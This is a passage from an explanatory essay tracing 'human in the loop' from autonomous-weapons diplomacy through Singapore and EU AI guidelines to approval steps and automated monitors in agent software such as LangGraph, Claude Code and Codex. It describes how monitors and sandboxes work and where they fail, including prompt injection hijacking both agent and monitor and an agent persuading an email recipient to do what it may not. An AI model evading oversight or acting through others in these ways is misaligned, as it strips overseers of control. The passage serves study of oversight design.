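Before the adoption, Türkiye asked to put on record its understanding that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also read the rule on mission parameters as allowing autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits a human had authorised beforehand. The statement is one country's interpretation and doesn't bind the others. Türkiye's position on constant control was close to that of the ICRC, which had already accepted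 that the law may not require direct control over the weapon. They differed more over what should follow, because Türkiye opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others weakened the text by insisting on late changes. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. Human Rights Watch also says the text now refers only to humanitarian law instead of international law in general. The chair's summary, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* preparatory meeting, refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which sounds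 somewhat broader.

Predictability was the most serious loss for human control. If an operator can't predict what a weapon will do, her judgment before launch is a guess, even with strict limits on area and time. The report still requires that people *can* understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. When the chair introduced similar wording on 3 September, he explained that understanding is difficult to ensure. A state might therefore comply by providing a good manual, even if the operator never reads it. Article 36 had wanted to require that users actually understand the system.

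The word "meaningful" had dropped out of the phrase "meaningful human control" well before September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. The change was partly one of wording, since the limits on targets, area and time achieve some of what campaigners wanted from the word "meaningful".

### The Review Conference

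The experts recommended that the November Review Conference endorse their work and decide by consensus what the group should do next. By September, 76 states supported negotiating a treaty. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties but short of the consensus required.

At the preparatory meeting, Austria called for a mandate to negotiate and warned that more deliberation would not resolve the remaining issues. Russia accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes, and it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. China supported further rules under the CCW and a mandate that everyone could accept. Britain wanted to preserve the consensus and continue within the CCW.

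Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then formally proposed negotiations. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots issued a joint statement calling for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a two-year mandate instead. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The new mandate lets the experts recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, Anews reports.

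Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries favour binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel are among the opponents. The month before, 163 countries had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, but it called for states to negotiate "an instrument", so voting for it didn't necessarily mean supporting a binding treaty.

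The ICRC regretted the outcome. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), it had also asked for a rule limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus is a legitimate target while it carries troops, but it may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. Requiring a human to approve the target wouldn't protect those civilians unless someone checked the bus again before the attack.

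Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW. Governments banned antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions through independent processes, where no single opponent could block the text. This approach could produce binding rules sooner, but a state that refused to join, such as Russia or the United States, would not have to follow them.

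## How AI guidelines adopted the loop terms

By June 2018, while governments at the UN were still arguing over whether to negotiate about weapons, Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) was applying the loop terms to commercial AI. One example in its *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018) is a program that approves travel insurance applications. The paper advises companies to choose safeguards that suit, among other things, the degree of automation, "e.g. man-in-the-loop or man-out-of-the-loop". It cites no source for either phrase, presumably because the commission expected readers to know them.

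PDPC's *Primer for Discussion Paper on AI and PD* (2018) defines "in the loop" and "out of the loop" and adds "over the loop", for a person who "has made a choice but relies on intelligent systems to suggest options". A driver who has decided to go to the airport and picks one of three routes on her navigation screen would be over the loop. She doesn't supervise anything, and she makes the final decision, as a person in the loop does, so "over the loop" and "in the loop" are hard to tell apart.

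In December 2018, AI HLEG, a panel of 52 experts advising the European Commission, published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. A passage on weapons borrows the language of the UN talks and warns of systems without "meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets". But the draft's requirement for human oversight of AI in general contains no loop terms. It calls for more or earlier human intervention when a system has a greater effect on society, and for people at work to be free to depart from a system's recommendation. Elsewhere the draft suggests an approval step, though not by that name, in which a system in difficulty could ask for a human operator before it continues.

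### The European definitions

The final version of the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, added the loop terms. The European Commission's page on the guidelines lists three approaches to oversight: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. The table compares their definitions with the earlier ones.

| Term | Human Rights Watch on weapons, 2012 | Singapore, 2018 | European experts, 2019 |
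|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The weapon attacks only on a person's command | A person relies on the system but makes the final decision | A person can intervene in every decision cycle |
| On the loop, or over it | A person oversees the weapon and can override it | A person has made a choice, and the system suggests options | A person can intervene during the design cycle and monitors the system in operation |
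| Out of the loop | The weapon attacks without human input | The system decides from a fixed set of scenarios | No definition |
| In command | No definition | No definition | A person can oversee the system's overall activity and effects, and decide when and how to use it |

In weapons policy, a person in the loop has to act before the machine does, whereas the European definition requires only that the person *can* act. For example, a program in a benefits office might decide claims and show each decision to an official for one minute, then send it out unless she stops it, even if she is away from her desk. She is on the loop by the weapons definition, because the program can proceed without her, but in the loop by the European definition, because she can intervene in every decision.

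The definition also depends on what counts as a decision cycle. For a program that reads X-rays, one cycle might be one patient. An email provider that filters 10 million messages a day makes 10 million decisions, and reviewing each for three seconds would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The expert group accepted that intervention in every cycle is often impossible or undesirable.

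The European definition of "on the loop" drops the override, which was central to the weapons definition. For example, a manager might monitor a program that screens 500 job applications a day, notice that it rejects everyone with a gap in their employment history, and ask the developers to correct it. This is a feedback loop in the engineers' sense, but if the correction takes two weeks, the program screens another 7,000 applications in the meantime. The manager fits the European definition throughout because she monitors the system and can have its design changed, but she cannot stop any individual rejection.

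The definition does include the control people have over a system when they design it. The three weapons classes leave this out, although the UN experts' 2019 principles also covered the earlier stages of a weapon's life.

"In command" is the broadest of the European terms. It includes oversight of a system's "broader economic, societal, legal and ethical impact" and can include deciding not to use the system at all, or ensuring that people can override its decisions. A hospital director who introduces software to rank emergency patients, reviews its effects each month and can withdraw it is in command, even if she never sees a patient's ranking. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon may be in much the same position. An arrangement that Human Rights Watch would call "out of the loop" can therefore be called "in command", a far more reassuring term, provided somebody monitors its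 overall effects.

Anderson and Fort object that "human in command" (HIC) is too general for an engineer to "design this system according to HIC". Their example is AI built deeply into a factory's production line, where switching the AI off won't solve every problem. This is a fair objection to the term as a design specification, but the term can be made concrete as a duty on managers. The hospital director can withdraw her software only if the nurses still know how to rank patients without it, so she has to keep them in practice.

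### Singapore's choice by severity and probability

Singapore turned its discussion paper into a voluntary guide for companies, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019). The revised edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), "clarified" that the human "over the loop" has a supervisory role. This was more than a clarification, because in 2018 the person over the loop chose from a list of options, and the new supervisory role is close to what "on the loop" means for weapons.

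Under Singapore's framework, companies should choose between the positions by considering how severe and how probable the harm from a decision could be. The commission contrasts medical diagnosis with product recommendations, where an autonomous decision arguably has less impact. A shop can reasonably let a program recommend shoes without human oversight, while a hospital would want a doctor to decide on a diagnosis. Campaigners wanted to ban weapons that leave humans out of the loop, but the framework makes the same position a sensible option when the risk of harm is low.

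Computer Weekly reports that DBS Bank considered a matrix of probability and severity for its anti-money-laundering model and chose "over the loop", which let the model make decisions about transactions.

The 2020 edition added the nature and reversibility of harm, and whether human involvement is feasible in practice. Data Protection Report's *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) explains the nature of harm as whether it is physical or intangible. Reversibility matters because a bank can release a wrongly blocked payment the next morning, but a hospital can't undo an operation.

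Severity and probability indicate how much a human check would be worth if it worked. They don't indicate how often the reviewer would notice a mistake. A rough formula for the value of requiring approval is

$$\text{gain per decision} = p \times s \times c - r$$

where $p$ is the probability of a harmful mistake, $s$ is its cost, $c$ is the share of mistakes that the reviewer catches, and $r$ is the cost of the review. In an invented example, a lender's program makes a mistake in 2% of its decisions, each mistake costs £2,000, and a review costs £5. If the reviewer catches half the mistakes, approval gains £15 per decision. If she sees only the program's score and catches one mistake in ten, approval loses £1 per decision, though the severity and probability of harm haven't changed.

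In January 2026 Singapore published a separate framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act over several steps. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and define checkpoints where a person must approve its actions. These checkpoints put a person in the loop in the most common current sense. The limits on autonomy and access apply whether or not anyone is monitoring the agent, like the UN text's limits on the area and duration of a weapon's search.

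### A law without the terms

The EU AI Act is binding law, though it doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. Recital 27 refers to the expert group's guidelines and repeats their requirement that humans can appropriately control and oversee AI systems. The recital leaves out the loop terms, as does Article 14, which sets the rules on human oversight of high-risk systems.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises what the Act expects of overseers. They must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, guard against automation bias and interpret the system's outputs, and they must have the power to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse those outputs. An official who can override a system but can't interpret its outputs is on the loop by the weapons definition, but she lacks some of what Article 14 is meant to give her.

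Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, such as from camera footage. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule is clearer than the phrase "in the loop" because it specifies the decision, the number of people and what has to wait.

The Act's next article, Article 15, does mention loops, in the engineers' sense. It requires developers to deal with "feedback loops" in systems that go on learning, where biased outputs can influence later inputs. For instance, if a program sends more police to one district, they may record more crime there, which may lead the program to send even more.

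Academics have since brought the loop terms back into discussion of the Act. *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 58 publications on the Act and divided human involvement into "human-on-the-loop", for checking and supervising, and "human-in-the-loop", for taking part in decisions. The Congressional Research Service also applied the loop terms to Directive 3000.09, which does not contain them either.

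### Who borrowed from whom

Mitchell and colleagues trace today's "human in the loop" to three lineages, which they think have converged in the person who uses an AI agent. The job of preventing unintended harm comes from aviation, and the job of authorising consequential actions comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. The third lineage is machine learning, where a person's responses can help to train the model. Someone who clicks "approve" before an agent sends a payment might do all three jobs at once by checking for mistakes, giving permission and supplying a training example.

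Mitchell and colleagues describe well what people now expect from the human, but their account is weaker as a history of the phrase. For the aviation lineage, they cite Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, which is about process plants as well as aircraft. The citation shows that they drew on human-factors research, but not that anyone who wrote AI guidelines took the phrase from there. Their account also leaves out the gunners and trackers of the 1950s, whose job was to steer and who did not authorise anything.

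Anderson and Fort found a 1993 use of "human in the loop" in machine learning, where it referred to people who train an algorithm. This was 19 years before Human Rights Watch used the loop terms to classify weapons. They don't establish how the phrase reached machine learning.

The clearest case of borrowing is the AI Act's use of the European guidelines, which a recital in the Act cites as a source. The Act adopted the guidelines' requirement for oversight but not the loop terms.

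The evidence linking the European guidelines to the weapons debate is indirect. The expert group's 2018 draft used phrases from the UN talks and supported a European Parliament resolution on autonomous weapons, so the group's members knew that debate before they adopted the loop terms. If they took the terms from it, they changed the meanings, because the guidelines mention an override only under "in command", not under "on the loop", and don't define "out of the loop". The phrase "decision cycle" seems more likely to come from robotics than from Boyd, because the draft describes learning systems by a "sense-plan-act" cycle, which is a robotics term.

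Singapore and the European group were in contact. In the foreword to the 2020 framework, the responsible minister credits feedback from taking part in the group. That edition also moved the meaning of "over the loop" towards supervision, but he doesn't link this change to the feedback. Singapore had defined its terms ten months before the European guidelines came out, so it could have influenced the group instead.

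"In command" has the best-documented origin of the three European terms. Anderson and Fort think the expert group coined or borrowed it in 2019, but they mention online uses from 2017. In May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, called for a "human-in-command" approach to AI. Catelijne Muller, who drafted the committee's opinion, later joined the expert group. The term therefore probably came from European social policy rather than from any of the three lineages, although armies have long used "command" for one person's authority over another.

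### Component or overseer

Anderson and Fort mainly argue that the loop terms combine two incompatible pictures of the human: a component that engineers simplify and then replace when they can, and an overseer who stands outside the system and answers for it. If engineers remove everyone, no one is left to oversee the system. Anderson and Fort conclude that the terms measure people "by how dispensable they are", which is a poor basis for ethics.

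Both pictures of the human, as a component and as an overseer, were there from the start, since Birmingham and Taylor treated steering and safety monitoring as separate jobs in 1954. The European definitions mention only the overseer. An official in a benefits office may spend all day clicking through cases at the program's pace, much like a component, but the definitions describe her only as someone who can intervene.

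But one person can be both a component and a supervisor. In Ferrell and Sheridan's supervisory control, the operator is a working part of the slow loop and oversees the fast one. McRuer and Krendel wrote equations for the pilot as a component and still insisted that he was in control.

The experiments by Wickens and Kessel and by Endsley and Kiris suggest that working as a component of a system can make a person better at overseeing it, at least until the work takes up all her attention. A company that automates her routine tasks to save money may therefore weaken the oversight it still expects from her.

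Anderson and Fort propose replacing the loop terms with a scale that rates a person's part in the community that makes a technology. Each person gets a three-digit score, with one digit from 1 to 3 for each of inclusion, guidance and persistence. These mean roughly how far the community values the person as an individual, how much say she has and how long she stays involved. People who label data for a self-driving car score between 111 and 113. A safety driver who can only press a red button to stop the car scores 112 or 113, and the developers of the car's algorithms score between 222 and 233.

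The scale shows how little influence the safety driver has over the car's design, which the loop terms don't show. But the scale can't replace the loop terms. If the car heads towards a cyclist, the safety driver can stop it, but the developers can't, even though they score higher on the scale.

### The charge that "on the loop" distances people

In *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (Carnegie Council, 2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen write that policymakers co-opted "on the loop" to distance humans further from systems. They also write that the engineers' original term required a human "in the loop" who could halt the machine. They cite no source for either claim.

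The claim about the engineers doesn't fit the history. A gunner in the loop was there to make the corrections, not to halt the gun. Someone who watches a machine and can halt it is closer to what people later called "on the loop". The earliest use of "on the loop" that Anderson and Fort found is in a 2000 paper on a "haptic museum", where visitors feel virtual objects through touch devices. There, the phrase refers to the difficulty of keeping a control loop stable with an unpredictable human in it, not to policy.

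The accusation against policymakers is partly right. The US Air Force's 2009 Flight Plan predicted that people would move from "in" to "on" the loop, which would put them further from individual decisions. But the Air Force said this openly and gave speed as the reason. Engineers had also moved operators away from the fast loop in the 1960s, long before they had this name for it. The accusation applies better to the European definition, which shifts human intervention from the system's operation to its design, though nothing in the expert group's draft suggests that the aim was to distance people from decisions.

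Leins and Kaspersen contrast today's supervisors with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that warnings of a nuclear attack were false. They say he had 30 minutes, whereas automated systems now decide in milliseconds. But as with the ship's missile defence, the time available depends mainly on how soon the threat will arrive. Petrov's role mattered at least as much as his 30 minutes. His job was to alert the leadership if the data supported it, so his post would send no alert unless he acted. If the computer had alerted them unless he objected, he would have had to object in time to stop the alert.

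Several of Leins and Kaspersen's seven objections repeat what Bainbridge and Endsley found about boredom and lost skills. Another is new and applies to every definition in the table. They point out that "human" usually means someone from a narrow group with the necessary access and training, who may not understand or represent the people outside the loop whom the system affects, such as the claimant whose benefits the program stops.

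Leins and Kaspersen reject the phrase "human on the loop". They recommend asking first whether automation is the right choice, and then involving experts from different fields throughout the system's design and use. The European group had called the power to make that choice "human in command", and had included intervention during design in its definition of "human on the loop".

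## Software agents that stop for human approval

The checkpoints that Singapore recommends are a standard feature of software for building AI agents, and the makers of that software call the feature "human in the loop". The agent halts before certain actions and carries them out only after a person has answered.

The loop here is the agent loop. Unlike a gunner's loop, it runs perfectly well with nobody in it, so a programmer who wants a person there has to add a place for her:

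```
repeat:
    reply = model(messages)
    add reply to messages
    if reply asks for no tool: return reply
    for each tool it asks for:
        if the policy flags the request:
            save everything and halt until a person answers
        run the tool, or record the refusal; add the result to messages
```

### A refund that needs approval

LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, has an `interrupt` function that pauses an agent. LangChain, the company that makes LangGraph, says one of the most common uses of the function is to ask a person for approval before a critical action.

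Suppose an online shop uses LangGraph for an agent that answers customers. A customer writes that a £180 coat arrived with a torn sleeve. The model generates a call to a tool that looks up the order, and then a call to one that sends refunds, with the order number and amount filled in. No money has moved yet, because the model has only produced text.

Before the refund tool runs, the program checks the request against a policy that the shop's programmer wrote. LangChain supplies a component in which the programmer lists the tools that need a person's decision, so an order lookup can run immediately while a refund waits. The policy can also depend on the details of the request, for example so that only refunds above £50 wait.

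This refund is above the limit, so the program saves its state, including the messages so far and the pending request, and halts. It stores the state under an identifier so that the state can be found again. LangChain recommends using a database for this in production. A copy in memory is enough for testing, but it is lost if the computer restarts.

A member of staff can now accept the refund, edit it or refuse it. If she accepts, the program loads the saved state, sends the money, adds the result to the messages and calls the model again. If she changes the amount to £90, the program sends £90. If she refuses, the model receives her reason instead of a result, and may propose a repair.

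For this one action, the shop has implemented level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's list, which Billings called management by consent. Editing goes a little further than level 5, because the person can change the action before the program carries it out.

When LangGraph resumes after a halt, it reruns the whole step that contained the halt, not just the lines after it. If that step emailed a customer before halting, it will email her again. LangChain therefore tells programmers to put such actions after the halt, or to write them so that running them twice has the same effect as running them once.

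### A person as a tool

LangChain's component also allows a fourth answer, "respond", for cases where the model calls a tool that sends a question to a person. For example, the model might use such a tool to check whether the shop still has the coat in a back room. A member of staff answers, and her reply goes back to the model as the tool's result, just as the results of a database search would. LangChain describes the human in this case as "acting as the tool".

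This is close to what engineers meant in the 1950s, when the person in the loop was a component. The programmer can specify the form of the answer, and LangGraph will reject one that doesn't fit. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the model can send the person one to four questions at a time, each with two to four options, though a developer can add a box for free text. The programmer simplifies the person's task so that the software can read the response, whereas Birmingham and Taylor simplified the operator's task so that he would respond more precisely.

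LangChain warns against using "respond" to deny an action, because LangGraph treats the text as the output of a successful tool call. If the member of staff answers the refund request with "respond" and types "no, don't refund this", the model might tell the customer that the money is on its way.

### How a coding agent determines when to ask

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, so the policy that selects which ones need approval matters more than it does for refunds. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks each request in a fixed order. First, small programs written by the developer can refuse the request. Next, deny rules can block it, and then ask rules can send it to a person. After that, the session's permission mode and any allow rules can let it through. If none of these settles the request, it goes to a person.

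For example, a developer might allow the command that runs her tests, set an ask rule for uploading code to a shared repository, and deny edits to a folder of passwords. The agent could then run the tests 40 times without asking and stop once, before the upload. The deny rule stops the agent's own editing tools, but a script that the agent runs could still write to the folder. For a stronger barrier, Anthropic refers developers to a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a program can reach. An approval step has a similar weakness, because a person who approves running a script also permits whatever the script does.

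Anthropic stresses that the program, not the model, enforces these rules. If a user types "ask me before you delete anything", the model will probably try to comply, but the message doesn't add an ask rule. A rule still applies when the model misunderstands or forgets an instruction.

### Why the loop can wait a week

In a software agent with an approval step, the model sends requests to tools and receives their results, all as text. One round usually takes seconds, but when the program halts for approval, it takes as long as the person needs to respond. The person reviews the request before it reaches the tool. She can accept, edit or refuse it, and if she does nothing, the action doesn't happen.

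An extra quarter of a second could make a gunner's loop unstable, but an agent can wait a second or a week for an answer without becoming unstable, because it makes no corrections while it is stopped. The delay makes the job take longer, as it did with Ferrell and Sheridan's mechanical arm on the Moon. A job with ten minutes of work and 12 approvals takes 16 minutes if the person answers each request in 30 seconds. If she answers between meetings and takes an hour on average, the job takes more than 12 hours.

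Ferrell and Sheridan saved time by giving the arm larger tasks, and Claude Code's "plan mode" does something similar. The agent reads the code, runs commands to explore it and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the source files until the user approves. The user can then approve each edit separately or let the agent carry out the plan with far fewer questions. The second option replaces many waits with one, but the user has to decide before seeing any edits.

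The world also keeps changing while the program is stopped. If a price changes at random moments, once every $T$ days on average, the chance that it is still the same after a wait of $t$ days is

$$P(\text{unchanged}) = e^{-t/T}$$

If a price changes every ten days on average, it is 99.6% likely to be the same after an hour but only about 50% likely to be the same after a week. LangChain advises programmers to recheck prices, stock and policies after a long halt, before the program acts. A programmer also has to decide whether a change cancels the approval, since someone who agreed to buy 100 shirts at £8 each hasn't agreed to pay £11.

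A delay can even cause a program to override a refusal, because LangGraph applies the programmer's policy again when the run resumes. Suppose the shop requires approval only outside office hours. The agent proposes a refund at 11 p.m., the program halts, and a manager refuses the refund at 9:30 the next morning. By then the policy no longer requires approval, so the program sends the money despite her refusal. LangChain warns programmers that a policy must always give the same result for the same request.

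### When nobody answers

LangGraph "waits indefinitely" for an answer, according to LangChain. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the function that asks the user can also stay pending forever. If a long wait is likely, the developer can have the program save the session, shut down and resume later. A request expires only if the developer writes code for that.

An unstable aircraft moves further and further off course if its pilot stops correcting it, and a supervised weapon attacks unless its supervisor vetoes the attack within the few seconds available.

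Stopping for approval isn't always safe. An agent that finds an intruder in a company's network on Friday evening may wait until Monday for permission to lock the stolen account. The agent's designer faces the same choice as the designer of a ship's defences, and might reasonably let the agent lock accounts without asking, since they are easy to unlock.

Claude Code can also deny requests without asking a person. When developers run it from a script, with nobody at the keyboard, it denies any request that needs approval unless they have provided a rule or another way to answer. With a setting called "don't ask", it denies every request it would otherwise ask about, even in an ordinary session.

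An agent stops while it waits for an answer to a question, but after a refusal it continues with the task. If it isn't allowed to install a library, for example, it might write its own version of the code, and by morning the developer has a finished program that she might never have wanted. If the agent had waited for an answer, she would have found a question on her screen and no program.

### OpenAI's advice in 2023

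In December 2023, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early set of recommendations by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. The paper argues that some decisions, such as making a large, irreversible financial transaction, are too important to delegate to an agent if there is even a small chance of a mistake. Requiring the user to authorise such actions keeps a "human-in-the-loop", which the paper calls a standard way to limit the worst failures.

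Shavit and colleagues credit the phrase to the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, whom DiNapoli also quotes on weapons. This citation is some of the clearer evidence for how the words reached agent software, and it leads to legal scholarship, not directly to control engineering or weapons policy. Shavit and colleagues also take from these scholars the point that a person may be in the loop for reasons other than reliability, such as providing someone to hold liable or preserving human dignity.

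In one example from Shavit and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. An approval step would prevent this if the user noticed what she was approving. Shavit and colleagues worried that users wouldn't have enough context to understand a request, and that those with many requests would have to rush. They asked whether measures such as a minimum review time could keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp".

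For less serious actions, they proposed a ledger that the user can read afterwards. This slows the agent down less, but they wanted the actions recorded there to be easier to reverse than those that need approval. Singapore's 2020 framework uses reversibility in a similar way.

They also suggested that agents could periodically "time out" until a human had reviewed and reauthorised them. Unlike a deadline for answering a request, this time limit applies to the agent rather than the person. Directive 3000.09 puts a comparable time limit on a weapon's attack.

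Shavit and colleagues pointed out that an agent might get around a restriction by acting through someone else. For example, an agent that is allowed to send email could persuade a recipient to do what the agent may not. A gate on the forbidden tool wouldn't stop this. They recommended strong controls on the agent's network access and warned that existing sandboxes might not contain very capable agents.

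They discussed using a second AI system to monitor the first, mainly because users may lack the time to read everything an agent has done. They warned that malicious text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the monitor, and then nobody would learn of the problem. They left open which kinds of human oversight would still be useful alongside such a monitor.

### A second model in place of the person

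By late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic offered a second model that answers many approval requests on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls on Codex, its coding agent. A sandbox limits what the agent can touch, usually to the current project, with network access off by default. An approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends eligible requests to a separate reviewer agent without changing the sandbox or the policy.

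OpenAI turns on automatic review in the sample settings it publishes with an account of how it uses Codex. Its network policy there lets the agent reach expected sites, blocks others and "requires approval for unfamiliar domains". Shavit and colleagues used "approval" in 2023 to mean a user's approval, but with automatic review on, an action can be approved without a person seeing it.

Anthropic has gone further by changing the default in Claude Code. New terminal sessions used to start in "Manual" mode, in which the user must approve most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic then made "auto mode" the starting mode on some of its plans, and since version 2.1.283 on all of them. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA,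 the US health privacy law, and anyone else can switch back to it.

The classifier doesn't review most file reads or most edits inside the project. It reviews other commands, and by default blocks actions such as deploying software to customers or deleting large amounts of stored data. If the developer has set an ask rule, the program still stops for her approval. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

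Anthropic's design partly addresses the danger that one malicious text could hijack both the agent and the classifier that judges its commands. When Claude Code itself sends a request to the classifier, it removes tool results, so the classifier doesn't read the web page or file that contains the text. The text can still influence the agent.

When a model on Anthropic's server reviews Claude Code's actions, Claude Code denies any action that gets no verdict. A failure of the reviewer therefore doesn't let an action through.

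Auto mode pauses when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This helps when the classifier is too strict. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Only blocks count toward these limits, so harmful commands that the classifier wrongly allows would not trigger the pause.

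In 2023 Shavit and colleagues asked how people could review many requests well, while the companies' later products send fewer requests to a person. This may leave the reviewer more time for the remaining requests, and it also means that "human in the loop" describes a smaller part of what these agents do.

### Approval as a separate service

In a company with ten agents, ten programmers might each write their own approval rules. One agent might ask a manager about refunds above £50 and another only about those above £500, and the records of the answers might be scattered among ten programs. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes moving approval out of the agents into a shared service. It compares this with earlier changes in business software, such as the move of data into separate databases in the 1970s.

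Before sending a refund, an agent submits a request to the service with the proposed action, the relevant facts and the criteria for approval. The service determines whether a person needs to decide. If not, it can return a decision itself. Otherwise, it works out who has the authority to decide and what kind of answer it needs from them, then contacts them through a suitable channel, such as email or Slack.

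The agent can get the decision in two ways. It can check the service repeatedly until an answer is ready, which works even on a laptop that outside computers can't contact. Or it can give the service an address to send the answer to, which avoids the repeated checks. The response also includes whether a person or an automatic process made the decision, since either can now approve a request.

Cheng and Cheng report no measurements of this design, so it is unclear whether the service catches more mistakes or saves time. They also specify no deadline, so an agent might keep requesting approval for two weeks while its manager is on holiday.

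LangChain advises that when a halted run resumes, the program should treat the resumption only as a sign that someone has come back, and check the outside approval system for the decision. If the decision is still pending, the program should halt again without submitting a second request. If someone has changed the request, it needs a new approval.

In Cheng and Cheng's design, the agent calls the service when it reaches a point that requires approval. A badly written agent that never calls it could send refunds without approval, unless the payment system blocked them. The service can look up the facts in the company's records or accept them from the agent. If it accepts them from the agent, a manager might approve a refund for a torn coat because the agent wrongly reported that the coat was torn.

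Cheng and Cheng also want the service to learn when to stop asking for approval. If managers repeatedly approve similar actions, the company might safely automate them, and if managers often overrule the agent, it might need tighter limits. This works only if managers judge each case. A manager who approves 500 requests without reading them produces the same record as one who checks 500 requests and finds them all good, so the company could remove the approval step even though nobody has checked the requests.

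### Answers that become training data

In machine learning, a human in the loop supplies data that improves a model. This meaning is still used alongside the newer one, in which a person approves an agent's actions. Cheng and Cheng's examples of "human-in-the-loop" include both approval steps and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they prefer.

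A person's answer at an approval step normally doesn't train the model. When the shop's employee refuses a refund, the software adds her reason to the messages for that conversation. She can sometimes change the program's rule for later requests without changing the model. OpenAI's kit for building agents, for example, lets a person choose "always approve" and saves that choice with the run.

Both meanings apply if a company keeps the employee's answers and uses them in training. Her decision about one coat could then influence how a later model handles thousands of refunds, though she may think it affects only that coat. Mitchell and colleagues warn that training can then reinforce poor oversight. If the agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them mistakes, and the employee accepts them all, the training data will contain 20 mistakes marked as correct. A model trained on that data might make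 such mistakes more often, and an employee who still accepts everything would add them to the next training set.

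## Software agents that people supervise while they run

Approval steps work only while somebody has time to answer the questions. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the platform that Anthropic's staff use most, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which reports on a September post by Anthropic about the pace of AI development. If each agent stopped once an hour for an approval that took one minute, the number of people at their screens would have to be

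$$\frac{30{,}000 \text{ approvals per hour} \times 1 \text{ minute}}{60 \text{ minutes per hour}} = 500$$

The agents also run at night and on weekends. A full-time employee covers about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so Anthropic would need about 2,100 people who did nothing but give approvals. If each approval took five minutes, it would need 10,500.

Even then, people would not see most of what the agents do. Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If those 30,000 agents made all of them, each agent made about one decision every 80 seconds. If each approval took ten seconds, approving every decision would occupy about 3,700 people at any moment.

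Anthropic uses software for nearly all of this checking. An automatic monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 that month. Another system checks the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person, which would fill little more than one person's working week if each took an hour. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagged share as one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies that people review roughly one transcript in every one to two million.

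These figures leave out the engineers who watch agents they started themselves. The low blocking rate could mean either that the agents rarely attempt harmful actions or that the monitor misses many of them.

The tasks are also getting longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of how long the tasks are that an agent can complete about half the time. For the most capable model compared, the tasks would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. A developer who hands over two days' work doesn't want to stay with the agent to approve each action.

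Human attention also limits how much a company gains from faster agents. The Decoder reports that code review by people has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, and connects this with Amdahl's law, a rule about processes in which only one part speeds up. If people's review takes a share $h$ of the original time and agents do everything else $s$ times faster, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + \dfrac{1-h}{s}}$$

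With $h$ at 25% and agents ten times as fast, the whole job goes about three times as fast. Infinitely fast agents would only raise that to four. The company can go faster than that only if people spend less time on review, and many builders now use "on the loop" for arrangements in which they do.

### What a person on the loop does

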